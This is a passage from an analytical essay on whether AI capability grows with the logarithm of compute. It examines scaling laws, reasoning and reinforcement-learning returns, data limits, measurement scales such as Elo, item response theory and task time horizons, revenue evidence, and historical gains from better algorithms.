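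Real tests behave in a broadly similar way. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), small and medium-sized models scored no better than chance on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but the probability they gave to the correct answers was still informative. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) predicts scores in two steps, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models. It first predicts the loss on a test's correct answers from the model's size and training text, then converts that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve.

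The relationship between loss and test results varies. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models of different sizes and training methods fell on one curve relating the two. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* had to fit separate curves for different training texts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical losses differed substantially on tasks. A developer can therefore predict a large model's loss more reliably than its performance on tasks.

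Critics have also drawn evidence from the upper end of the S-curve. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. But on that curve, models already score 90 per cent at about 10^25 FLOP and level off near 95 per cent, so further returns would be small for any model. The same models could gain much more on a harder test.

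### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more compute when the model runs. A model can write out many intermediate steps before it answers, or make several attempts at the same problem.

Repeated attempts alone can make the number of problems a model solves grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On a test of 100 problems, for example, a model's chance of success per attempt might range from nearly certain to one in 100,000, with 20 problems in each tenfold band. Making ten times as many attempts would then produce correct answers to about 20 more problems, whether the model goes from one attempt to ten or from 1,000 to 10,000. The gains end when the model has solved the hardest band, and they require some way to recognise a correct answer among the wrong ones.

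The broadest recent measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. On the five main sets they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. Scores kept rising well past the usual limits on research mathematics (FrontierMath), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam), command-line tasks and cybersecurity. The gains were weaker on other tasks.

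These results probably overstate what an ordinary user would gain. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the main runs they learned after each one whether it was right. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give that feedback, although a programmer with a good set of automatic tests can. Some samples were also small. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so solving one more raised the score by eight percentage points.

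Newer models usually scored higher than older ones when both had large inference budgets. McFadyen and colleagues therefore warn that tests with tight budgets increasingly understate what the latest models can do. The finding also complicates the logarithmic formula. If the formula simply adds a logarithm for training compute to another for inference compute, doubling inference compute should raise every model's score by the same amount, but in these tests the gain depended on the model.

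Using more inference compute for reasoning can lower a model's accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, giving them between 500 and 16,000 tokens per problem. The gain from each additional 500 tokens shrank, and past 12,000 tokens accuracy fell. Both models date from 2025 and are small by current standards, so the turning point is weak evidence about newer systems.

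### Reinforcement learning and its price

Models learn to use long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. This stage comes after training on ordinary text and has its own returns to compute.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time measuring them. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted more reliably than a power law:

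R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b).

R is the share of unseen problems of the same kind that the model solves, R₀ is that share at the start, and R_max is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and b determines how steep the curve is. If b is 1, the model has made 9 per cent of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50 per cent at C_mid, 91 per cent at ten times C_mid and 99 per cent at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase beyond C_mid therefore adds 41 per cent of the possible gain, and the next adds only 8 per cent.

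In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. Different methods had different ceilings. Just using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent of problems solved. Each ceiling applies to one model and one method, not to reinforcement learning in general.

A doubling is a short range for testing a curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute to its training runs, and both fitted the data well. The two differed clearly only in later measurements, and which one predicted better varied from run to run. On one mathematics test, the S-curve's best-fitting ceiling was 100 per cent, the highest value allowed. A good straight-line fit to such data is therefore weak evidence that logarithmic returns will continue.

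In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published test results for its reasoning models to compare the gains from adding compute to reinforcement learning and to inference. He found that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Since 10,000 is the square of 100, doubling reinforcement learning compute adds about half as much as doubling inference compute.

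Reinforcement learning could still produce rapid gains at first because developers started with so little of it. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, 3.75 per cent of the compute used for the earlier training on text. Ten times as much would have raised the total training compute by only a third, but 100 times as much would have multiplied the total by 4.6, and 10,000 times as much by about 360. Ord concludes that such increases will soon be impractical, and that most further gains from this approach must come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

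Whether more training or more reasoning is the better choice depends on how much people use the model. Suppose Ord's ratio held for R1-Zero and an ordinary answer took one second of chip time. A ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning would take a billion chip-hours, while 100 times more reasoning would add 99 seconds of chip time to every answer. The extra training would use less compute overall after about 36 billion answers. But it would occupy 100,000 chips for about 14 months, so few companies could attempt it, however many answers they expected to sell.

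Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that when a model can solve a task by reasoning more, using more reasoning often seems more efficient than training it further. But it points out that reinforcement learning can also make possible tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of reasoning. It adds that Ord's ratio rests on little data, and that methods have probably improved substantially since o1 and o3, the OpenAI models he studied. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls quickly, so performance that seems too expensive one year may be affordable a few years later.

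Both can be right, because falling costs raise what a company can achieve with a fixed budget, while Ord's ratio describes how much more it gets by multiplying its budget at a given time. His ratio is better evidence about the models he studied than about reinforcement learning in general, because a method with a higher ceiling would change the ratio.

### Limits of training data

The gains from larger training runs on text depend on the developer finding more text. With the corrected constants, making the best use of 10^26 FLOP takes about 16 trillion tokens, and 10^28 FLOP takes about 155 trillion. If the text runs out, the developer can still enlarge the model, but the term B/D^β stops shrinking. With 10 trillion tokens, that term stays at 0.037 however much compute the developer uses.

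Developers can train on the same text several times. According to research summarised in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text, there are worthwhile gains up to about 16, and passes beyond 40 add nothing. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual way to model this, in which the value of each further pass falls exponentially. If U is the amount of distinct text and R is the number of passes after the first, the text is worth

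U × (1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

tokens of new text, where R* is a fitted constant. With R* at 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes 10.5 times and 40 passes 14.9 times. However long training continues, the value never exceeds 16 times. Returns to compute are logarithmic or better on none of the usual scales once a developer is close to that limit, because both the text and its effective value have stopped growing.

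Even this may be too optimistic for a very large model, which can memorise its training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the Hoffmann formula cannot represent this, because it always predicts a lower loss for a larger model and doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. Better methods help here too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, but with as much compute as was useful. Penalising large weights made the models keep improving as they grew, and combining the predictions of several models helped further. The best combination scored more than 9 per cent better on three tests than the best single model without the penalty. Nobody knows how well these methods work with a hundred thousand times as much text.

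Reinforcement learning partly avoids the shortage of good text because the model produces its own attempts and a computer checks them. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that developers may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly by training on such experience. This is most plausible in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It is harder to see what would replace the missing text in subjects where nobody can check an answer quickly.

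### Altman's formula against this evidence

Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources is right in its general form. In pre-training, reasoning and reinforcement learning, developers have had to multiply compute to get each further noticeable gain. Over a hundredfold or thousandfold range of compute, a logarithm often describes the results well.

Over wider ranges of compute, whether returns are logarithmic depends on how intelligence is measured. Returns are worse than logarithmic if the measure is how low the loss is, and S-shaped if it is the score on a fixed test. If the measure is the number of times the reducible loss has halved, Altman's formula is exactly right, given the scaling law. Each halving takes about 49 times the compute, according to the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. But estimates of the irreducible loss are too uncertain for anyone to count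 the halvings for today's largest models.

The resources he lists (training compute, data and inference compute) also can't be added up as one sum of money inside a single logarithm, because more compute does little for a developer who has run out of useful data, and more reasoning can help one model a great deal and another not at all. In *Three Observations* he wrote that developers can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting gains. The experiments support this only over the ranges that researchers have measured, provided that the data grow too, and every version of the Hoffmann formula includes a minimum loss that scaling can't reduce.

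Genewein and colleagues write that if effective compute, which counts savings from better algorithms as additional hardware, keeps growing exponentially, the abilities of the best models could grow linearly, exponentially or at some rate in between. We can't tell which from a scaling law, because it predicts how well a model guesses the next token, and a small improvement in those guesses might let a model complete a month's work where it would previously have failed.

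## Whether the logarithm lies in the measuring scale

The same returns to hardware can be logarithmic on one scale and follow a power law on another. Suppose a program's score rises by 10 points with each doubling of hardware, and its owner earns 20 per cent more for every 10 points. The score grows with the logarithm of the hardware, while the earnings grow by 20 per cent per doubling, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.26.

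In general, if E = a + b log₂(H), and another quantity V is multiplied by g for each added unit of E, then

V = kH^(b log₂ g),

where k is a constant. Anyone who calls the returns to hardware poor therefore has to explain why E matters more than V.

Psychologists had a similar dispute about the senses. Ernst Weber had observed that the smallest increase people notice in a weight or a light is proportional to its existing intensity. In 1860 Gustav Fechner counted each noticeable increase as an equal step in sensation, which makes sensation the logarithm of the stimulus. A century later Stanley Smith Stevens asked people to rate the strength of a sensation with numbers, and he got power laws. Much of the disagreement came from how each man measured sensation.

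### Elo ratings as logarithms of odds

Elo ratings measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale. If one player is rated d points above another, the odds in the stronger player's favour are 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. If a program gains 60 points per doubling of compute, each doubling multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.41, the square root of 2, so its odds grow roughly as the square root of compute.

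The table applies this to some of the gains measured in chess and Hex.

| Case | Elo points per doubling | Odds multiply by | Exponent of the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14, balanced openings | 21 | 1.13 | 0.17 |
| Example above | 60 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| History of chess programs | 73 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Training compute in Hex | 150 | 2.37 | 1.25 |

In Hex, the odds of winning grow faster than compute. Measuring programs by their odds therefore shows increasing returns, while measuring them by ratings shows logarithmic returns, even though both measures give the same predictions for every match.

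Odds aren't the right measure for every purpose either. A program with odds of 1,000 to 1 loses about one game in a thousand, and doubling its odds roughly halves the number of losses. A person who plays it once a week would be unlikely to notice the change, but a casino that pays a large prize whenever the program loses would save about half the prize money.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

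Psychologists use the same mathematics to compare people who have taken different tests. In item response theory, each person has an ability θ and each question a difficulty D, and the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − D))).

The constant α determines how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker candidates. With α at 1, a person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 per cent, and two units raise it to 88. The odds of a correct answer are e^(α(θ − D)), so ability is a logarithm of odds, as a chess rating is, with the question in place of the opponent.

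The prediction depends on θ and D only through their difference, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change it. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change it either, if α is divided by that number. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on a scale of this kind, describes the scale's origin and unit as arbitrary.

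Ability and difficulty can also be put on an exponential scale, which matters more for the logarithm. Let A = e^θ and B = e^D. The chance of a correct answer is then A^α/(A^α + B^α), which gives the same prediction as the formula in θ and D for every person and every question. If θ grows with the logarithm of compute, A grows as a power of compute. No test result can show whether θ or A is a model's real ability.

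The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a widely used overall score for AI models, comes from a closely related method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests, using each model's average score on a test instead of its individual answers. The fit makes it possible to compare models that were never run on the same test. The difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, was set to zero. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

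*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published index rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As with usefulness under Claasen's law, the ratio of two scores has no meaning, so GPT-5 cannot be called 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single number also hides differences between kinds of skill. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better on a programming test than expected from their overall scores, and worse on a test that involved images.

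Ho and colleagues also compared ability with training compute in three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained the four sizes in each generation in the same way, so they differed mainly in compute. Ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by an average of 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute. The averages for each generation ranged from about 0.28 to 0.46. The method doesn't assume any relationship between ability and compute, so the straight line comes from the data, although the data cover only twelve models.

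### Whether log compute is the natural scale

Both scales fit equally well, but the logarithm gives a much simpler picture of test scores, which is an argument for treating it as the natural scale. This argument uses effective compute instead of raw compute. Models' scores on a test, plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, usually form a roughly symmetrical S-curve. By a rough count, going from 10 to 90 per cent typically takes about ten times as much effective compute, though it can take anywhere from three to a hundred times as much. Plotted against effective compute itself, the curves would be lopsided, and those for hard tests would be enormously wider than those for easy ones.

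The same argument can apply to human intelligence. On IQ tests designed with item response theory, the chance of answering a question correctly typically rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of about 50 IQ points. If a tenfold increase in effective compute covers the same stretch of the S-curve, it may be equivalent to 50 IQ points. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 tenfold increases, more than anyone has a plausible plan for.

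This conversion is very imprecise. The range is 25 to 70 points for IQ questions and threefold to a hundredfold for AI tests, so a tenfold increase could correspond to anything from about 12 to 140 points. The conversion also compares single questions with whole tests, whose curves are wider when they mix easy and hard questions. And an IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the human average, where there are no people to calibrate the scale against.

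A more basic objection is that test writers choose how hard to make AI tests. They rarely publish a test that models already pass, and they mix difficulties so that the test stays useful for a while. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. This seriously weakens the argument from the width of the curves. It is a smaller problem for the LLaMA comparison, in which Ho and colleagues estimated each test's difficulty and slope separately from the models' abilities.

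Even if the logarithm is the natural scale for ability, steady growth in points could have sudden effects. Some tasks are nearly impossible below a certain level and routine a little above it. In a direct conflict, a lead of 100 points could be decisive at any level, because the stronger side can look for problems it can solve and its opponent can't.

### The length of a task

A step or an hour of work is a more meaningful unit than a point of ability, since a task of 200 steps really is twice as long as one of 100. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is p^n, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is

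n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point but makes the manageable task ten times as long. When mistakes are rare, halving their rate doubles the manageable length. If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, this length therefore grows as a power law with the same exponent.

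A better-sounding scale doesn't reduce the compute needed for an improvement. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines a language model's accuracy as 1 divided by its loss, so that the exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues describes growth in accuracy instead of decline in loss. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so doubling it takes about a million times as much compute, the same increase needed to halve the loss.

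In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how the length of task a model can complete depends on its size. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so failures had to come from errors in carrying out the steps.

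All but the smallest models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 per cent accuracy before the fifteenth turn. With a constant success rate of 99 per cent, it would have lasted 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

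To find out why models got worse over successive turns, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. Models made more errors when their record contained more. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was error-free, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

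In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the largest number of words that each could add up with at least 80 per cent success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each model's error rate was constant, GPT-5 made one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Their success rates per step would have been 99.99 and 99.81 per cent. Most tests could not detect that difference, yet GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long.

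The calculation assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes. A model with 99 per cent success per step that corrects nine out of ten errors could do tasks of about 693 steps instead of 69. An ordinary computer program can add up the numbers without error, so long sums are a limited guide to long projects. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary for long projects, but not sufficient.

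### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures the length of a task by estimating how long it takes a human expert. It uses more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times per task and fitted an S-curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

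METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at under four minutes for GPT-4 and roughly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than three years later. A forum post also called *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the acceleration to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning from a low base, and expects growth to slow again.

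The newest values are much less certain. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR has to find the task length at which a model starts failing often. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours.

Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. The same model could therefore have a horizon of 2 hours on one set of tasks and 100 hours on another, so the tasks need to be specified even though horizons are measured in real units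 of time.

Whether horizons follow a power law in compute is harder to establish, because most of the evidence shows how they grow over time, while methods and compute improve together. Ho and colleagues provide two formulas that can be combined. Their ability score C predicts METR's horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, through

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. In the LLaMA models, C rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Multiplying 3.69 by 0.168 gives an exponent of 0.62, so a tenfold increase in training compute would make the horizon about four times as long. Doubling the horizon would take three times the compute, whether it started at an hour or a month.

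The values range from 0.44 to 0.74 across the three LLaMA generations, and the true uncertainty is greater. The combination assumes that a gain in ability from a larger training run lengthens tasks as much as an equal gain from training a model to reason. This can't be tested on the LLaMA models, since they were weak at long tasks and came before most of the growth in horizons. A power law is plausible on this evidence, but nobody has shown it by varying compute alone in recent models.

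The power law may also fail for long tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports strong disagreement about how far horizons will outpace a power law in effective compute. A person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, because few of the skills are new. If models reach that point, or learn to repair mistakes as fast as they make them, a modest increase in ability could make their horizons practically unlimited, which no power law allows.

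### What customers will pay

Sinha and colleagues suggest that task length may be a better guide to economic value than accuracy on short questions, since employers often pay people for their time. But value need not rise in proportion to performance. Under Claasen's law, a consumer gains the same amount from each doubling of a phone's memory. In other cases, a small improvement in accuracy is worth a great deal. If an automatic translator makes one serious mistake per hundred pages, a publisher still has to pay someone to check every page. If it makes one per million pages, the publisher may stop checking and save the whole salary.

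Revenue gives some evidence of which pattern has been more common. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that the annual revenue of the leading AI company had so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about 17 per cent per point. The project's forecasting model treats the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. Together, these relationships imply that revenue follows a power law in effective compute.

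This supports Altman's view that equal steps of intelligence become more and more valuable, though the growth is exponential and he claimed it was faster. Revenue can still grow more slowly than compute, even if it grows exponentially with ability. At the rate Ho and colleagues found for the LLaMA models, a tenfold increase in training compute would add about 9 to 11 ECI points, which would correspond to four to six times the revenue. These figures are rough and leave out gains from better methods.

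Revenue and the index may also be related in large part because both rose over the same period. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anything that grew about tenfold a year over that period would also have grown about tenfold per 15 points, whatever the cause. Customers might have spent much more each year even if the models had stopped improving, because firms take time to discover a product and build it into their work.

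Differences between companies support the same conclusion. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, then more than tripled in the next three months. Both companies sell models near the top of the index, so ability alone can't explain such different growth rates. The AI Futures Project adds that revenue depends on a company's profit margins and the share of its compute used to serve customers, and expects growth to slow.

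Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may differ from what they gain. *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research found no correlation between its business customers' use of AI and their revenue per employee. The benefits may take longer to appear, or customers may be paying for benefits they only hope to get. Either way, high spending is weak evidence of large gains.

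### The scale that matters for a singularity

A self-improvement loop depends on how much each improvement in software contributes to the next, and neither a company's revenue nor a consumer's satisfaction measures this directly. Claasen questioned what consumers would gain from ever more computing power, but the same conference paper also described a positive feedback loop, in which advances in silicon make powerful digital systems possible and those systems in turn demand further advances. The two views are compatible, because the loop could continue even if phone owners gained little from each round.

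An invented example shows how much depends on this choice of scale. A system's ability rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in hardware. In one case, every 10 points add the equivalent of one researcher. In the other, every 15 points multiply the system's contribution by ten, as has happened with revenue. A thousandfold increase in hardware therefore adds the equivalent of three researchers in the first case and multiplies the contribution by 100 in the second.

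| Hardware | Ability | Researchers, if each 10 points add one | Researchers, if each 15 points multiply by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 110 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 120 | 3 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 4 | 100 |

Anyone who saw only the first two columns would call the returns logarithmic. A laboratory would have four researchers' worth of help in the third column and a hundred researchers' worth in the last.

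More hardware can speed up research without making any model more capable. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* distinguishes three uses of better algorithms: running more copies of a system, running it faster, or making it more intelligent. A laboratory with ten times the hardware can run ten copies of the same model instead of one, which is a linear return in the number of workers. But ten copies may produce much less than ten times the progress if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same experiments.

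The AI Futures Project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, a measure closer to research that compares how fast software engineers at AI companies work with AI and without it. It prefers uplift to time horizons partly because it is easier to say what uplift would correspond to fully automated programming. It also thinks that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, is closer to a power law in effective compute than time horizons are. But programming is only part of research. If it takes up half of a project, Amdahl's law implies that even instant programming would only double the project's speed.

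Uplift is also much harder to measure than a chess rating. The AI Futures Project notes that developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join a METR trial, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that timing is difficult because many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once. A developer may run four two-hour tasks in parallel and finish them all in two hours, so timing each task separately would miss most of the gain.

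## How far better algorithms raise the ceiling

A better algorithm can improve a program without any change in hardware. An algorithm that gives the same results with one-eighth of the hardware improves the program as much as three doublings of hardware would. In the formula E = a + b log₂(H), an algorithm that needs only 1/g of the hardware at every size raises a by b log₂(g) and leaves b unchanged. If the saving grows with the size of the machine, b can rise too, as it did when alpha-beta pruning doubled the extra depth that chess programs gain from each doubling of speed.

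The claim that no program will ever exceed a + b log₂(H) is therefore a claim about the best possible algorithm, which may not exist.

### Whether there is a fastest program

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. He showed how to construct a yes-or-no question about numbers such that, for every program that answers it, another program needs only the logarithm of the number of steps. If the first takes a million steps, the second takes about 20, and a third improves on the second in the same way. Each program is guaranteed to be faster only on large enough inputs, and the inputs may have to be larger for each new program, so the number of steps for any one input doesn't shrink to zero.

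This paradox does not arise on real computers, because only finitely many programs can fit in a finite memory. On any fixed test with a time limit, one of those programs must do at least as well as all the others, so every machine has a ceiling. Nobody can find it by trying every program, since there are more than 10^300 programs just 1,000 bits long. The theorem also suggests that the best program may keep changing as machines grow, so tests of any single program can understate what the next doubling of hardware makes possible.

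Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described one program that in a sense matches the fastest program for every precisely specified problem. It starts from any correct program, however slow, and divides the computer's time three ways. A tenth goes to listing all possible proofs, in search of proofs that some other program gives the same answers within a stated time. Another tenth goes to calculating those time limits for the input at hand. The rest goes to running whichever program has the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, in case a better one turns up. If t(x) is the proven time limit of the best program on input x, the total time is at most

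5 t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c.

The constants c and d don't depend on x. Hutter avoids Blum's paradox by considering only programs that have such proofs.

The factor of five would be tolerable, but c is roughly 2 to the power of the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as a line and a half of text, c has more than 300 digits. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed a 36-digit number of steps. Hutter himself called these constants "tremendous". His program also doesn't help with tasks for which nobody can specify the right answer exactly, such as writing a good translation.

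### The distance from the ceiling in one well-studied problem

The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. Later methods have brought the exponent down to about 2.37, but they are faster only on tables far too large for any computer. The exponent can't fall below 2, because a program has to read all 2n² numbers.

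Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns takes 69 billion multiplications with the schoolbook method and as few as 14 billion with Strassen's, although Strassen's extra additions offset much of the saving. Any program has to read the 34 million numbers in the tables, so the best possible one could need up to about 400 times fewer steps than Strassen's multiplications alone. After more than half a century of work, nobody knows how much of that reduction is achievable.

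Ordinary programs are much further from the ceiling. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied tables of this size on one 18-core computer with a series of programs. All the programs used the schoolbook method.

| Version of the program | Seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| Using all 18 cores | 70 | 366 |
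| Dividing the work to suit the fast memory on the chip | 3.8 | 6,727 |
| Using instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.41 | 62,806 |

The full speed-up equals nearly 16 doublings of hardware speed. The last version ran at about 40 per cent of the computer's peak arithmetic speed, so without a better method it could become at most 2.5 times faster. Few programs have this much to gain, because people who multiply large tables in Python normally call a library that experts have already tuned, though most code has not been tuned this way.

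Such waste tends to build up. Wirth's law, a forerunner of Lanier's "reverse Moore's Law", holds that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth discussed it in 1995 and credited the idea to his colleague Martin Reiser. Wirth blamed rapid hardware growth, which hides the effects of bloat, and customers who can't tell essential features from nice extras. In a later variant, the speed of software halves every 18 months, which would exactly cancel a doubling of hardware speed in that time. After 15 years of this, a program would run no faster than before, while a lean version would run about a thousand times faster. Some of the apparent waste saves programmers' time or makes programs safer, so removing it all would not always be an improvement.

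### Gains from algorithms since the 1960s

The most quoted measurement comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. In 1988, a certain production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of the day. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, or 15 doublings in 15 years. There are similar claims for other calculations. For sparse linear systems, which are sets of equations with few unknowns in each, hardware reportedly brought a ten-thousandfold gain over 25 years and software a millionfold gain.

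People repeat these examples because they are impressive, so they are a poor guide to the average. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new programs on many planning problems. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, while algorithms had improved ninefold for linear problems and about fiftyfold for those that also require whole-number answers. These averages leave out some of the largest gains, because the old programs could not solve many of the newer problems in a reasonable time.

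Katja Grace (2013) collected evidence from a wider range of fields in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. The domains were Boolean satisfiability (SAT), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Better algorithms typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware did. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from hardware. The record for factoring large numbers had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, while computing power rose ten-thousandfold over two decades, and Grace could not separate the effect of algorithms from that of hardware. She also warned that the data were noisy and that people had chosen several of the examples because they showed fast progress.

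Sherry and Thompson (2021) largely avoided that problem in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of all the known methods for one problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all. In 14 per cent, a much faster method had replaced one whose running time grows exponentially. The rest were in between, and the gain depended heavily on the size of the problem. For problems with a thousand items, 18 per cent of families had improved faster than hardware. The share was 30 per cent for a million items and 43 per cent for a billion.

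These figures come from worst-case formulas, which miss improvements that help only on typical inputs. They still show that one can't assume a general rate of algorithmic progress. Where the work required no longer grows exponentially, a logarithm fitted to the older programs would have fitted the later ones badly, but for half the families it would have needed little correction.

### Efficiency gains in language models

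Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much the training compute needed for a given result falls each year. For the standard historical estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a scaling law with an added time trend to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues put the total implied gain at 22,000-fold, or about 2.8-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a wide 95 per cent interval for the halving time, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to yearly gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

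In December 2025, Ho and colleagues made another estimate with their scale of ability. They used the LLaMA models to work out how much ability comes from compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Those methods accounted for about 0.3 of the roughly 0.55 units gained each year. Gaining 0.3 units from compute alone would take about six times as much compute, so they concluded that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year.

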